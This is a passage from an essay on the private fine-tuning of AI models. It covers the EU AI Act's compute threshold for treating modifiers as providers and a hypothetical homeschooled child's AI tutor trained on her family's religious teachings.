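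The duty to present opposing views also fails for private copies of a model because the state can't enforce it. An owner can train his copy to leave those views out, and nobody can make him read them if they appear. Kunzman's advice to encourage civic virtue by persuasion instead of compulsion fits this case well.

Companies could do some of the persuading. Gârbacea suggests designing models to satisfy the user as far as possible while keeping a minimum variety of viewpoints, and notes that many people do not want to live in a bubble. A chatbot could offer the best opposing argument by default and let users turn the feature off. This would help people who became one-sided by accident, but not people who chose to hear only one side.

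### When European law treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents.

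A person who modifies somebody else's model can become a provider too. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission takes the view that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

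This threshold is high. The computing needed for training is typically proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a third of the computing means about a third of the data. Suppose the original developer trained the pastor's model on 9 trillion words. The pastor would have to train it on more than 3 trillion. Preaching a 4,000-word sermon every week for forty years would give him about 8.3 million words, and he would need some 360,000 times as many.

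The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but expects more to as people use more computing. Anyone whose modification reaches it generally has to document only their own changes and the data they added. But if the original model had systemic risk, they also take on the heavier duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that factors other than computing may also indicate a significant change, and that the Commission has not settled whether a series of small modifications should be counted together. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

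Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

None of this is likely to affect a model that its owner never shares. Someone is a provider only if they place the model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge. The Act also imposes duties on "deployers", who use AI systems, but its text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts individuals whose use is purely personal and non-professional. A pastor who asks his model about his own doubts is probably exempt, but using it to prepare sermons is arguably professional. The exemption depends on the purpose of the use, not on whom it might harm, although legislators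 recognized in the European Commission's *Recital 13* that a system may affect people other than its user.

Where the law requires notice of homeschooling, ordinary families have to submit a name and address, however much or little they plan to teach. The European threshold exempts nearly everyone who modifies a model, but the few it covers have to do far more. It is also based on the amount of training rather than the subject. A company could cross it by training a model on an enormous number of medical papers and leave the model's values much as they were. Training on a modest set of religious questions and answers might change the model's advice on marriage while staying far below the threshold.

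The Commission's rule is meant to identify new capabilities and risks, so this is not a defect, but the rule does not work like a notice requirement for people who privately change a model's values. They probably do not need one. Notice of homeschooling is useful because it lets an official ask how a child is doing, while a register of private models would mostly list software that adults use by themselves. Notice would be easier to justify when someone offers a modified model to other people, especially children.

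### A home tutor with the family's beliefs

Kunzman predicted in 2012 that online learning would blur the line between schooling and the rest of life for more and more families. A customized AI tutor could blur it further. Suppose Anna is a homeschooled ten-year-old whose mother downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on the family's curriculum and their church's teachings. The model explains fractions patiently and can help with chemistry, which her mother never learned. It also answers questions about God, marriage and the age of the earth as her parents would.

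A tutor that is good at chemistry partly answers Curren and Blokhuis's objection that ordinary parents lack the expertise to teach secondary-school subjects. But it may also replace the textbooks, library books and online teachers through which many homeschooled children encounter people who don't share all their parents' opinions. Swift, who sees school as a corrective to the home, would have particular reason to worry about this. If Anna asks whether the earth is billions of years old, as her cousin says, the tutor will give her mother's answer, probably in more detail than her mother could. The tutor also will not notice a bruise on Anna's arm unless she mentions it.

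Gârbacea's limits on personalization are hard to apply here. They require factual accuracy to stay the same for everyone, so the tutor could not teach that the earth is 6,000 years old. Yet parents may teach this from a book in much of the United States, and even Dietrich would allow it as long as Anna could learn about evolution. A state that permits the book would struggle to justify forbidding the software. It could argue that software, unlike a book, can answer a child's doubts as they arise, but her mother can do that too, and the state cannot forbid her to.

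For moral and religious subjects, Gârbacea relies on users being able to see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them. In this family, Anna talks to the model, but her mother has those controls. The case for personalization rests on respect for people's choice of their own values, so it cannot justify one person choosing them for another. Anna's mother has to rely instead on parental authority, as Gilles or Moschella would defend it, and the limits of that authority apply whether she teaches through a model or in person.

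The AI Act would probably impose no duties on her. Her modification is far too small, she does not supply the model to anyone commercially, and teaching her own daughter is presumably a personal activity. A company that sold religious AI tutors to thousands of families would be in a different position. Oversight of Anna's education therefore falls to education law, and Kunzman's basic skills test needs no changes, because an examiner can find out whether Anna can read and add fractions without knowing who or what taught her.

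Officials could learn much more by inspecting the tutor. If it saved its conversations, they would have a record of every lesson, which is far better evidence than a parent's log. But they would also have everything Anna had asked in confidence, including questions about her parents. If officials demanded such records routinely, the state would see more of a family's life than any home visitor does. Demanding the records would be reasonable only if officials already had grounds for concern, such as a credible report of abuse, and even then they should ask for no more than they need.

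A narrower rule for companies that sell AI tutors for children would be easy to defend. If a child writes that someone at home is hurting her, the tutor should tell her how to get help, and her parents should not be able to turn this off. Parents of every religion could accept that rule, and an examiner could test for it in minutes. However, Anna's mother could train that answer out of her private copy without anyone knowing, and the person who gives Anna her reading test might then be the only outsider she could tell.
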